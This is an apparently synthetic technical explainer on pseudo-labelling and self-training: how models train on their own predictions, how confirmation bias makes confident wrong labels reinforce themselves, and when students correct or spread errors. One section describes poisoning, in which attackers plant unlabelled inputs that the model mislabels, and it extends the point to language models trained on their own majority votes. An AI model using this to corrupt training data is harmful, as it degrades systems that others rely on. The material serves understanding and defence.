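# Pseudo-labelling and corrupted targets: how self-training amplifies its own errors and how attackers exploit it

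## How a model comes to train on its own predictions

Pseudo-labelling is a way of training a machine-learning model on unlabelled data. The model predicts an answer for each example, and training then treats that answer as if a person had supplied it. The technique is a form of semi-supervised learning, which learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It appeals to practitioners because labels cost money and raw data is often very cheap. But if a prediction is wrong, the model trains on a wrong answer, and nothing in the procedure marks it as wrong.

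### Predictions, confidence and loss

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A labelled example is an input with its correct answer, such as a photograph and the word "cat", and an unlabelled example is the input alone. Given a photograph, a classifier with three classes might return a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The highest probability, here 0.7, is the model's confidence. Confidence need not match how often the model is right. A classifier can assign "cat" a probability of 0.99 for each of a thousand photographs when three hundred of them show something else.

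Training usually measures how far a prediction is from its target with a loss called cross-entropy. When the target is a single class, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that class. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "fox" 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36, when the target is "cat", and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, when it is "fox". Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss, so the target class gains probability whether or not it is the right class.

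Entropy is a related quantity that involves no target. It measures how spread out a prediction is, and it equals the sum of each probability times minus its own logarithm. For 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 the entropy is about 0.80. An even split over three classes gives 1.10, the maximum, and a prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gives 0.11. Low entropy means that the model puts most of the probability on one class, which may still be the wrong one.

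### The self-training loop

In self-training, a model first trains on the seed labels, which people have assigned to a small set of examples. It then predicts a class for every example in the unlabelled pool. A selection rule keeps some of these predictions, normally the most confident, and adds them to the training data as pseudo-labels. The model trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the designer wants. According to *Self-Training the Neurochaos Learning Algorithm* (2026), the most common version selects predictions by a fixed confidence threshold. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces self-training to papers of 1965 and 1975.

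The cluster assumption is the usual explanation for how a model can learn from its own answers when no new human knowledge enters after the seed labels. Under this assumption, inputs of one class tend to form dense clumps with sparse regions between them, so a good boundary between classes should run through the sparse regions. A few seed labels name each clump, and the unlabelled examples show where the clumps end. The explanation does not apply where real data lacks this shape.

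Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gave the method its modern form. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) counts his paper as the first application of pseudo-labelling to deep learning for images. Lee's network takes the class with the highest predicted probability as the label of each unlabelled image, and recomputes that label at every update of the parameters. The total loss is

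L = (average loss on labelled images) + α(t) × (average loss on pseudo-labelled images)

where the weight α(t) is zero at first and climbs in a straight line to 3 as training goes on. The slow climb matters, because early predictions are poor and a large weight would drown the real labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Lee trained on 600 labelled images and treated most of the rest as unlabelled. Pseudo-labels cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. With 100 labels the error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%.

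Lee argued that his method amounts to entropy regularisation, an earlier technique that rewards a network for confident predictions on unlabelled data. His measurements fit the argument, with the average entropy on unlabelled digits dropping from 0.0349 to 0.0067. The method has no confidence threshold, although Sohn and colleagues attribute one to it. Every unlabelled image gets a pseudo-label, however unsure the network is, and only the schedule for α(t) limits how much these labels affect training.

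### FixMatch

FixMatch, the algorithm that Sohn and colleagues published in 2020, adds a threshold and joins pseudo-labelling to consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer for differently altered copies of one input. For each unlabelled image it does the following:

1. It makes a lightly altered copy by flipping the image half of the time and shifting it by up to 12.5%.
2. The model predicts class probabilities for this copy. If the confidence reaches 0.95, the top class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing at this step.
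3. It makes a second, strongly altered copy, with heavy random distortions and a blanked-out patch.
4. The model trains to predict the pseudo-label from the strongly altered copy.

Write p(·) for the model's predicted probabilities, α for a light alteration (no longer Lee's weight), A for a strong one, and H for cross-entropy. Let q = p(α(u)) be the prediction on the lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image u, and let q̂ be its top class. The full loss is then

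ℓ = ℓₛ + λ ℓᵤ

ℓₛ = average over labelled images x with label y of H(y, p(α(x)))

ℓᵤ = average over unlabelled images u of 1[max(q) ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p(A(u)))

The bracketed term equals 1 when the confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1, and used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images in each training step. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to "cat" on the lightly altered copy and 0.60 to "cat" on the strongly altered one. Because 0.97 is above τ, the image counts, and its loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If the first figure were 0.90, the loss would be zero. If the photograph shows a dog, the loss is still 0.51, because ℓᵤ does not include the true label.

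Early in training, few predictions reach the 0.95 threshold, so the labelled images dominate. As the model grows more confident, it trains on more of the unlabelled ones. The threshold therefore serves much the same purpose as Lee's schedule. The difference between the two alterations was essential. When Sohn and colleagues used a light alteration both to produce the labels and to train on them, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to guessing. When they used a strong alteration to produce the labels, training diverged.

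With 250 labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling in the same codebase. With 40 labels, four per class, it averaged 88.61% accuracy. With one label per class, accuracy depended heavily on which ten images were labelled. Labelling the most typical examples gave a median accuracy of 78%, while labelling outliers left accuracy at 10%, which is chance.

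Researchers still use FixMatch in 2026. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a module that reuses rejected images to five base methods. The first is FixMatch, which they use without changing its selection rule. With 100 labels, their unmodified FixMatch has an error of 6.01% on STL-10, a ten-class photograph benchmark, but 53.19% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *μMatch* (2026) applies FixMatch to electron microscopy, using the threshold to select which pixels enter the loss.

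### Hard and soft labels, teachers and students

A pseudo-label can be hard or soft. The hard label for the prediction 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 is "cat", or 1, 0, 0, which discards the model's uncertainty. The soft label keeps the three probabilities as the target. Lee's method and FixMatch use hard labels. Sohn and colleagues also tried softer targets and found no significant difference when they used a confidence threshold.

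It also matters which model does the labelling. In Lee's method and in FixMatch, a single model labels data for itself as it trains, so an error it learns at one step can soon return as a target. Alternatively, one model, the teacher, can label data for another, the student. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher on the labelled images of ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and had it label a pool that initially held about 300 million other images. They then trained a student at least as large as the teacher on both sets, adding random distortions and other noise to make its task harder. The student became the next teacher, and accuracy reached 88.4% after three rounds. They attribute 2.9 percentage points of the gain over the best earlier network in the same family to the procedure, and another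 0.5 to the larger network. Hard and soft labels both worked, though soft labels worked slightly better on images from outside the benchmark's domain.

Xie and colleagues preferred a separate teacher because a model's labels are inaccurate early in training. Mean Teacher, an older method, is an intermediate case because its teacher is a running average of the student's own parameters. A separate teacher slows the feedback but doesn't remove it, because the student labels the data in the next round and its mistakes end up in those labels.

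### Why pseudo-label errors are not random noise

A corrupted target is a training target that differs from the true answer, by accident or by design. Self-training can produce many of them. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling*, ran a shortened FixMatch with labels on 10% of each dataset, then took the top class as the pseudo-label for every remaining image, with no threshold at that last stage. The pseudo-labels were right for 95.4% of CIFAR-10, but for only 64.0% of ImageNet and 61.7% of Food-101, whose dishes look much alike. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, trained FixMatch on photographs of birds, keeping the labelled share at 15% while raising the number of species from 10 to 200. Its test accuracy fell rapidly, along with the accuracy of its pseudo-labels.

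Neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, provided the errors are random and there is enough data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every clean one, and the network still scored above 90%. If random labels fall evenly on ten digits, then among 101 labels for similar images the right digit gets about eleven and each wrong digit about ten. With enough data, the network can learn from that small difference. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks, given unlimited data, approach the best possible classifier as long as the chance of a wrong label stays below (K−1)/K for K classes, or 90% for ten.

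How much label error a classifier can tolerate depends on how the errors are distributed. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sorts label errors into those that depend on nothing, on the true class alone, or on the input as well. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) works out how each type affects a classifier. Suppose an image is certainly a cat, there are ten classes, and an error rate of 50% is spread evenly over the other nine. "Cat" is still by far the most likely label, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.056 for each other class, and it stays the most likely until the error rate reaches 90%. If all the errors on cats go to "dog", that threshold drops to 50%. If the errors depend on the input, no overall error rate is safe, because the effect depends on the rate at each input.

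Pseudo-labels are an extreme case of this last kind. A trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and tends to give that answer to similar inputs too. Suppose it mistakes tabby cats in snow for foxes. It will label nearly every such photograph "fox", so its error rate on those photographs will be close to 100%, even if the rate over the whole pool is 2%. Adding more of these photographs won't average out the errors, because most of the new labels will be wrong too. Only outside evidence can correct them, such as a seed label on one of these photographs or the influence of similar examples that the model labels correctly.

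*Boxes2Pixels* (2026) trains an industrial defect detector on outlines drawn by another model. The typical errors are shadows marked as defects and thin, faint defects that are missed. These errors are systematic and recur on similar images. Theoretical work has been slow to account for this. *Towards Robust Pseudo-Label Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still uses uniform noise as its baseline, though it acknowledges that real pseudo-label errors may be correlated.

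Oyen and colleagues tested a small network on artificial two-dimensional data and found that accuracy fell markedly at label error rates of 10% and 20%. This was for the most damaging placement, with the wrong labels on the points farthest from any class boundary. A model's own mistakes probably gather nearer the boundaries, where the classes are hard to tell apart, so the result is more useful for judging the danger of deliberately placed errors than for estimating the harm from accidental ones.

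Kamabattula, Musini and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it got 80% of its training images right, then kept its predictions as labels, so the wrong 20% were the network's own mistakes. A second set of labels had the same number of errors and the same confusions between classes, but on images picked at random. A fresh network trained on the random errors learned the correct labels first and did not fit the wrong ones for a while. With the network-made errers, it fitted right and wrong labels together from the start, and the pattern held on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong. Kamabattula and colleagues did not show that network-made errors reduce accuracy more than random ones, and test accuracy with the network-made errors stayed fairly level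 late in training. But the comparison undermines any defence that finds bad labels by waiting to see which ones a network is slow to learn.

A model can also repeat wrong labels in the pseudo-labels it makes. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), a study of training on faulty labels, found that among mislabelled examples with high cleanliness ratings, the model's own target repeated the faulty label 99.7% of the time. This overfitting of a model to its own wrong pseudo-labels is called confirmation bias.

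### Poisoning, and why unlabelled data invites it

The corrupted targets described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also make a model fail deliberately, in two broad ways. The first is to alter an input to the finished model, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph so that the classifier mislabels it. The model's parameters don't change, so the attack affects only that input. The second is poisoning, which means placing chosen inputs in the data a model learns from in order to change its later behaviour. Poisoning changes the parameters, so it can affect inputs that the attacker never touches. The distinction is less clear in test-time adaptation, where a deployed model keeps learning from the inputs it is asked to classify.

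In ordinary supervised learning, an attacker who poisons the training data must either insert false labels or craft inputs that mislead the model even when correctly labelled. Pseudo-labelling removes this obstacle because the attacker can supply unlabelled inputs and the model will label them itself. Roughly the same holds for language models that train on their own majority vote, where the attacker would supply only the question.

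The security concern starts from the premise that unlabelled data takes little labour to obtain because nobody reviews it. Sohn and colleagues recommend semi-supervised learning because such data "can often be obtained with minimal human labor", and Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026) make the same argument in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*. The labour saved is that of looking at each example. At one second per image, the 300 million images of Xie and colleagues would take one person more than nine years without a break, and anyone who looked at an image could also label it. Many of those images belonged to none of ImageNet's categories. Xie and colleagues screened the full set with a small classifier, kept images with a confidence above 0.3, and took at most 130,000 of the most confident per class.

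In a self-training pipeline, the model's prediction becomes the label, and its confidence determines whether that label is accepted. An input that the model misclassifies with high confidence therefore enters the training set with a wrong label. An attacker can exploit this by adding such inputs to the unlabelled data, but not every system gives outsiders that access. A hospital that collects scans from its own machines leaves them little opportunity to add any, whereas a system that gathers images from the open web or user uploads accepts material from strangers.

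## How a wrong prediction reinforces itself

A training step makes a model more confident in the label it trains on, whether or not that label is correct. When the label is a wrong pseudo-label, taken from the model's own prediction, the model will usually repeat the error with more confidence.

### What one training step does

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits s₁ to s_K into probabilities:

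pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Let c be the class with the highest probability, which becomes the hard pseudo-label. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_c, and its derivative with respect to each logit is

∂L/∂sₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the class c and 0 for all the others. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative. For class c the derivative is p_c − 1, which is negative, so the logit goes up. For every other class it is pₖ, which is positive, so the logit goes down. If a photograph of a dog carries the pseudo-label "cat", then "dog" is one of the classes that training pushes down. The push on each rejected class is proportional to its probability, so the runner-up, which is often the right answer, loses the most.

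With two classes, one number describes the whole prediction. Let z be the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right one, so that the wrong class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the model picks the wrong class as its pseudo-label, a descent step of size 1 on z adds 1 − p to it. Starting from a mild mistake, with p at 0.60, three steps give the following:

| Step | z | Probability of the wrong class | Loss against the pseudo-label | Loss against the true label |
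|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.59 |

The fourth column is the loss that the designer can monitor, and it falls steadily, as it would in a healthy training run. Computing the last column requires the true label, which nobody has. At the nineteenth step, the probability of the wrong class passes 0.95, FixMatch's usual confidence threshold.

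The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how hard the mistake is to undo. A step on the true label subtracts p from z. At the start, one such step is enough to reverse the prediction. After three steps of self-training it takes two, and after nineteen it takes four. The number grows slowly because a step on the true label changes z most when the mistake is confident, while a step on the pseudo-label changes z less as p approaches 1. The error therefore persists because the image has no true label to train on, not because the loss function prevents correction.

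### Entropy, soft labels and second views

Lee argued that pseudo-labelling amounts to entropy regularisation, and the two-class case shows how far the likeness goes. The entropy of the prediction is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −z, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), so

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

A descent step on the entropy therefore adds z · p(1 − p) to z, which moves any nonzero z further from 0 without changing its sign. The only fixed point is z = 0, and it is unstable. If nothing else intervenes, repeated steps take an image with a probability of 0.51 for the wrong class to near certainty for that class, and an image that starts at 0.49 to near certainty for the right one.

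Hard pseudo-labels follow the same rule, because the label switches from one class to the other at z = 0, but they move z further when the model is unsure. At p = 0.60, a step on the entropy moves z by about 0.10, and a step on the hard label moves it by 0.40. As the prediction approaches an even split, the entropy step shrinks to zero, while the hard-label step stays close to 0.5. Without a threshold, hard labels therefore commit the model quickly on the images where its answer is little better than chance.

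An unsharpened soft label does not reinforce an error if it is the model's current prediction for the same copy of the image and training treats it as a constant. The derivative is then pₖ − pₖ = 0 for every class, so the label doesn't change the model. For the error to grow, something else must be added, such as sharpening, which at its limit produces a hard label. For example, squaring the probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 and rescaling them gives 0.69 and 0.31, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.69 is enough to push the model towards the wrong class.

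A wrong prediction can also reinforce itself through a second view of the same image. FixMatch takes its label from one altered copy and trains on another. If the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.60 on the first copy and 0.50 on the second, even a soft label will pull the second prediction up toward 0.60. The model uses the same parameters for both copies, so the first prediction tends to rise as well.

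Wang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with bird species, attribute part of the problem to cross-entropy. It fits a boundary between each class and all the others, and they argue that false labels easily shift that boundary. Their alternative loss compares the network's internal representation of an image with those of a group of images that share its pseudo-label. The members of the group compete, so a mislabelled member that doesn't much resemble the image has little influence. With labels on 15% of a set of photographs of 196 types of car, the same pretrained network reached 72.50% accuracy with this loss and 40.93% with cross-entropy. The competition presumably helps only while most of the members that resemble the image are correctly labelled.

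### From one input to its neighbours

A training step on one image changes parameters that every other image also passes through. The effect is easiest to see in a simple model where z is a weighted sum of the input's features, z = w·x. There, a hard-label step on x changes the margin of another input x′ by

(1 − p) · (x·x′)

where x·x′ measures how much the two inputs have in common. Let this similarity be 0.9, with p again at 0.60 for x, and suppose that the model still has x′ right, giving the wrong class a probability of 0.45. The step on x adds 0.36 to the margin of x′, and the probability of the wrong class rises to 0.54. The model now has both inputs wrong, and the next pseudo-label for x′ will be wrong too. Deep networks are not linear, but the same thing happens to the extent that two images activate the network in similar ways.

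A confidence threshold slows the spread of wrong labels but doesn't prevent it. For example, a threshold of 0.95 excludes an image whose wrong class has a confidence of 0.94. But if a similar image is already in the training set with the same wrong label at 0.97, each training step adds about 0.027 to the excluded image's margin. The margin has to grow by 0.19 to cross the threshold, which takes about eight steps. In the next round, the image enters the training set with its wrong label and starts to affect its own neighbours in the same way. Correct labels also spread like this, which is why self-training works when most of the labels in a neighbourhood are right.

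Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, observed this pattern in FixMatch. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class. Although the labelled and unlabelled images were both evenly divided among the ten classes, some classes received far too many pseudo-labels and others too few. The imbalance was worst early in training, but it persisted. Ships, for example, were often labelled "plane". They attribute much of the imbalance to classes that look alike, and say the model can almost never correct its mistakes on confusing images by itself. When they subtracted a running average of the model's bias towards each class from its logits before assigning labels, the pseudo-labels became nearly balanced by the late stages of training. This is good evidence that the feedback sustained the imbalance. The feedback probably did not start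 it, since they found a similar imbalance in CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, before any self-training on the benchmark. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 ImageNet pictures to one class, about three times as many as belonged there.

Another way to interrupt the feedback is to avoid training the output layer that produces the pseudo-labels directly on them. In *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that aggressive training on pseudo-labels enlarged the bias in certain categories. They added a second output layer that learns from the pseudo-labels, while the original layer still produces them but isn't directly trained on their errors.

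### Confirmation bias in a controlled comparison

Researchers usually cite *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) for the term "confirmation bias" and the basic measurements. Arazo and colleagues trained a 13-layer network for ten passes on the labelled images alone. They then gave every unlabelled image a soft pseudo-label, with no confidence threshold, and updated these labels after each pass, for 400 passes in all. Training on soft labels alone would barely change the model, but the loss also includes an entropy term that sharpens its predictions. Another term discourages the network from putting every image into one class.

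They then tested two remedies. The first, mixup, trains on blends of two images and blends the labels in the same proportion:

x = δxₐ + (1 − δ)x_b

y = δyₐ + (1 − δ)y_b

with δ drawn at random between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7 and the labels are "cat" and "dog", the target is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The derivative pₖ − yₖ reaches zero when the model gives "cat" 0.7, so training stops short of certainty. The second remedy guarantees a minimum number of truly labelled images in each batch, the group of images that the network uses for one update. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and batches of 100, a random batch holds only about one labelled image. Arazo and colleagues raised this to 16 by repeating the labelled images more often.

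The table gives the error rates, in per cent, on images held out for validation:

| Version | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, naive pseudo-labelling did worse than training the same network on the labelled images alone, which gave a test error of 43.64%. With 4,000 labels, the labelled images alone gave 19.26%, and naive pseudo-labelling improved on that considerably. So the procedure helped only with the better starting model. These comparisons are approximate because the figures for labelled images alone come from the test set and from runs with stronger image alterations.

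Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about the images it misclassified. In naive training this certainty rose sharply, much like the climb from 0.60 to 0.80 in the worked example, and both remedies lowered it. They say soft labels did better than hard ones, but all four versions in the table use soft labels, so the table doesn't show how much they help.

The two-class model helps explain why repeating true labels works. Take a group of images that the network treats alike, and let a be the share of training appearances in that group that carry the true label, while the rest carry the same wrong pseudo-label. The average step on z is −a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p), which simplifies to (1 − a) − p, so p settles at 1 − a. The wrong answer persists while a is below one half, but once a exceeds one half, p falls below 0.5 and the pseudo-labels switch to the right class. Repetition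 raises a without any new labelling, but too much of it can increase the error. With 64 labelled images per batch, the error on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels went back up to 19.40%, perhaps because the network saw the same few images too often.

The choice of network also mattered. With both remedies and 500 labels, a wide residual network still had an error of 29.50%. Arazo and colleagues report that it failed to learn the labelled images properly while fitting the wrong pseudo-labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the error to 14.14% at a rate of 0.1, but at a rate of 0.3 the error was 30.56%. With dropout at 0.1 and stronger alterations of the images, the error fell to 10.94%.

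### What happens without true labels

If true labels limit the errors, removing them partway through training should let the errors grow. Martí i Rabadán, Bujwid and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They took several networks already trained on labelled images and continued training them with FixMatch's pseudo-label loss alone. Every network's accuracy rose at first, with the best one going from 87.39% to 92.9%. Accuracy then dropped suddenly to near random guessing, while the networks continued to fit their pseudo-labels.

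They attribute the collapse to accumulated errors with no true labels to correct them. The loss does not penalize this collapse, because a network that puts every image into one class with full confidence agrees perfectly with its own pseudo-labels. The networks collapsed even though they had started at 92.9% accuracy, at which point most of their pseudo-labels must have been right.

Martí i Rabadán and colleagues also compared the usual practice of repeating labelled images with random sampling from all the data. With 40 labels, repetition gave 83.44% and random sampling 73.90%. With 4,000 labels, the results were practically equal. Training six times longer closed the gap even with 40 labels (85.40% and 86.59%, with a spread of several points between runs). Some of the long runs with few labels and random sampling dipped suddenly but recovered. Apparently a few true labels, seen only occasionally,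 were enough for the network to recover, so "almost never" seems too strong as a general claim about self-correction.

### Few seed labels

With fewer seed labels, the first model makes more mistakes, and there are fewer known labels to correct them. One would expect these effects to compound. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, measured the result with FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch that adjusts its confidence threshold for each class. They trained it on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, with 2, 5, 10 and 20 labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 and 20 labels per class, and markedly less accurate with 2. The drop was steeper on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 94.86% with 40 labels to 59.06% with 10.

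Wen and colleagues use the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels to measure confirmation bias, but low accuracy could simply reflect a poor start, without any amplification. A further experiment on the crescents gives better evidence. For five passes over the data, they mixed in extra pseudo-labels obtained by grouping nearby points, beginning either at the very start of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The extra labels helped most when added at the start. If errors did not reinforce themselves, there would be less reason for the timing to matter.

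On CIFAR-10 with ten randomly chosen labelled images, a similar early correction raised average accuracy from 58.17% to 68.01%, but with only three runs and a spread of 13 to 16 points, this gain could be luck. Choosing more typical images to label had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 76.65% without the correction and 82.95% with it.

The share of wrong pseudo-labels also affects a separate student model trained on another network's labels. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) concerns training such students to withstand deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-100, as the share of wrong pseudo-labels grew from 30% to around 50%, the student's final accuracy fell by around 30% and its resistance to altered images fell by around 20%.

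*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) found a milder effect when it tested pseudo-labelling on photographs of clouds and checked the accepted labels against the true ones. Only 2.3% of the accepted labels were wrong when 40% of the images had human labels, and 5.4% were wrong when only 1% did. Even without much confirmation bias, pseudo-labelling brought little improvement, mainly because the confident predictions fell on easy, distinctive skies from which the model had little left to learn.

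### Wrong seed labels

All of these experiments assume the seed labels are correct, but human labels often aren't. In *You can't handle the (dirty) truth*, Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024) cite estimated label error rates of up to 10% in widely used benchmarks and 20–40% in some human-labelled data. To test the effect of such errors, they generated artificial points in two classes, with 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled, and randomly flipped between 10% and 45% of the seed labels. With these errors, pseudo-labelling barely improved on a model that used only the 100 labelled points, over 20 runs.

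These flips were random, and large amounts of data can average out random errors. Self-training, however, turns an isolated human mistake into a cluster of consistent errors. A model that fits a flipped seed label will give the same wrong label to the unlabelled points around it, and those points then return as training data that appears to support the label. In the version of self-training that Seedat and colleagues describe, these errors are permanent because the procedure never revisits a pseudo-label after adding it to the training set. FixMatch recomputes its labels, so they can still change.

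Their remedy filters both the seed labels and the pseudo-labels. It saves the model at several points during training and computes the probability p that each saved version gives to an example's label. It keeps the example if the average p is high and the average p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty, is low. When about 30% of the seed labels were flipped, this raised performance by around 20% over both alternatives.

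They also tried FixMatch on CIFAR-10 images with labels that included real mistakes by paid annotators. With 1,000 of these labels, FixMatch reached 82.6% accuracy without the filter and 85.2% with it. In Sohn and colleagues' original tests, it reached about 95% with 250 correct labels. The training set-ups differ, so the mistakes may not explain the whole gap, but it suggests that a small set of careful labels is more useful than a larger set with many mistakes.

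The filter may not do as well against a network's own mistakes. It relies on bad labels being slow or difficult to learn, but Kamabattula and colleagues found that a network fits its own errors as early as it fits correct labels. A confident wrong pseudo-label has a high p and a low p(1 − p), the values that the filter accepts.

### Later rounds

Pseudo-labels do not always get worse with each round of self-training. A weak model can still gain from its own labels, although a strong one has more to lose. *FlexSSL* (2023) recorded accuracy after each round on a task where known labels spread to related examples. When few labels were missing, accuracy began high, then fluctuated and declined as more doubtful pseudo-labels were added. When many were missing, it began low and rose slowly, but never became high.

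Attempts to correct pseudo-labels during training have also had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues found that a learned correction used with only an adaptive threshold did not improve accuracy and could lower it. The correction helped when they combined it with a rule for choosing which examples to correct.

*Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) tracked pseudo-labels that began as CLIP's guesses, with no human labels for the images. The method under study, N2L, refines hard labels over three rounds, but it corrected few errors after the first round and sometimes overwrote correct labels. An alternative method keeps soft labels and adjusts them to each class's estimated frequency. It did much better on photographs of aircraft, raising label accuracy from 53.85% to 69.00% in one setting and from 39.36% to 50.92% in another. When N2L trained on hard labels from this alternative,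 with everything else unchanged, its average accuracy on the aircraft rose by 3.58% and 4.66% in the two settings.

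## When self-training corrects errors and when it spreads them

A student trained only on its teacher's labels can become more accurate than the teacher, even though some of those labels are wrong. Arazo and colleagues found that naive pseudo-labelling helped when it started from 4,000 true labels and hurt when it started from 500. The outcome depends on both how many labels are wrong and where they fall among the correct ones.

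### A two-cluster example

Suppose an unlabelled pool holds 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and no cat resembles any dog. The cats are numbered so that each one resembles its neighbours, the cats up to ten places away. The teacher labels every dog correctly but mislabels 100 cats as dogs. In each round of self-training, every photograph takes the most common label among itself and its neighbours. This vote crudely approximates a network that treats similar images alike.

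If the 100 wrong labels fall on cats 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 995, two or three of a typical cat's 21 votes are wrong, so a single round corrects all 100 labels.

Suppose the 100 wrong labels instead fall on cats 401 to 500, perhaps because those cats were sitting in snow. All 21 votes for cat 450 are "dog". Cat 401, at the edge of the block, gets ten votes for "cat" from outside it and eleven for "dog", including its own, so it stays wrong. Cat 400 gets eleven votes for "cat" and ten for "dog", so it stays right. The same 100 labels stay wrong after any number of rounds, although the teacher was 90% accurate on cats in both cases.

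Voting can also spread errors. If the teacher labels 600 of the 1,000 cats as dogs, and these errors are evenly spaced along the row, "dog" wins every vote and all the cats end up mislabelled.

A stricter rule than voting would correct the block of snowy cats labelled "dog". If the student had to give every pair of neighbours the same label, all the cats would share one label, because each is linked to the next. Choosing "cat" would contradict 100 of the teacher's labels, while choosing "dog" would contradict 900. But if the snowy cats resembled no other cats, they would not be linked to the rest. The student could then label them all "dog" without contradicting the teacher or giving neighbours different labels.

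### Expansion and separation

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) formalized this intuition in a theorem for deep networks. Most earlier analyses of self-training dealt with linear models, often on normally distributed data.

Let B(x) be the set of inputs within a small distance r of some altered copy of x, such as a flipped or shifted version. Two inputs x and x′ are neighbours if B(x) and B(x′) overlap. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains V and every neighbour of its members. The theorem requires the data to satisfy two conditions.

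Expansion means that every small part of a class has a considerably larger neighbourhood. Write Pᵢ(V) for the share of class i that lies in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a,

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

In the row of cats, the neighbourhood of the 100 scattered mistakes includes all 1,000 cats, so it is larger than the set of mistakes by a factor of 10. The neighbourhood of the snow block includes only 120 cats (the 100 in the block and ten on either side), a factor of 1.2.

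Separation means that few inputs lie close to another class. Let R(G) be the share of inputs x for which a classifier G's predicted class changes somewhere within B(x). For the perfect classifier G*, separation requires R(G*) to be at most a small number μ.

Both conditions describe the whole population of possible inputs. Expansion would fail on a training set, where even two photographs of the same breed are usually too far apart to count as neighbours. The network has to extrapolate between them, and Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on how many unlabelled examples this takes.

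### When the student beats its teacher

The student in the theorem minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher's labels and its inconsistency R(G). FixMatch's loss is a practical relative of this objective. Let ā be the teacher's error rate on its worst class. The theorem requires ā to be below 1/3 and the expansion factor to be above 3 for sets up to that size. With c as the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/ā, the best student satisfies

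Err(student) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Err(teacher) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

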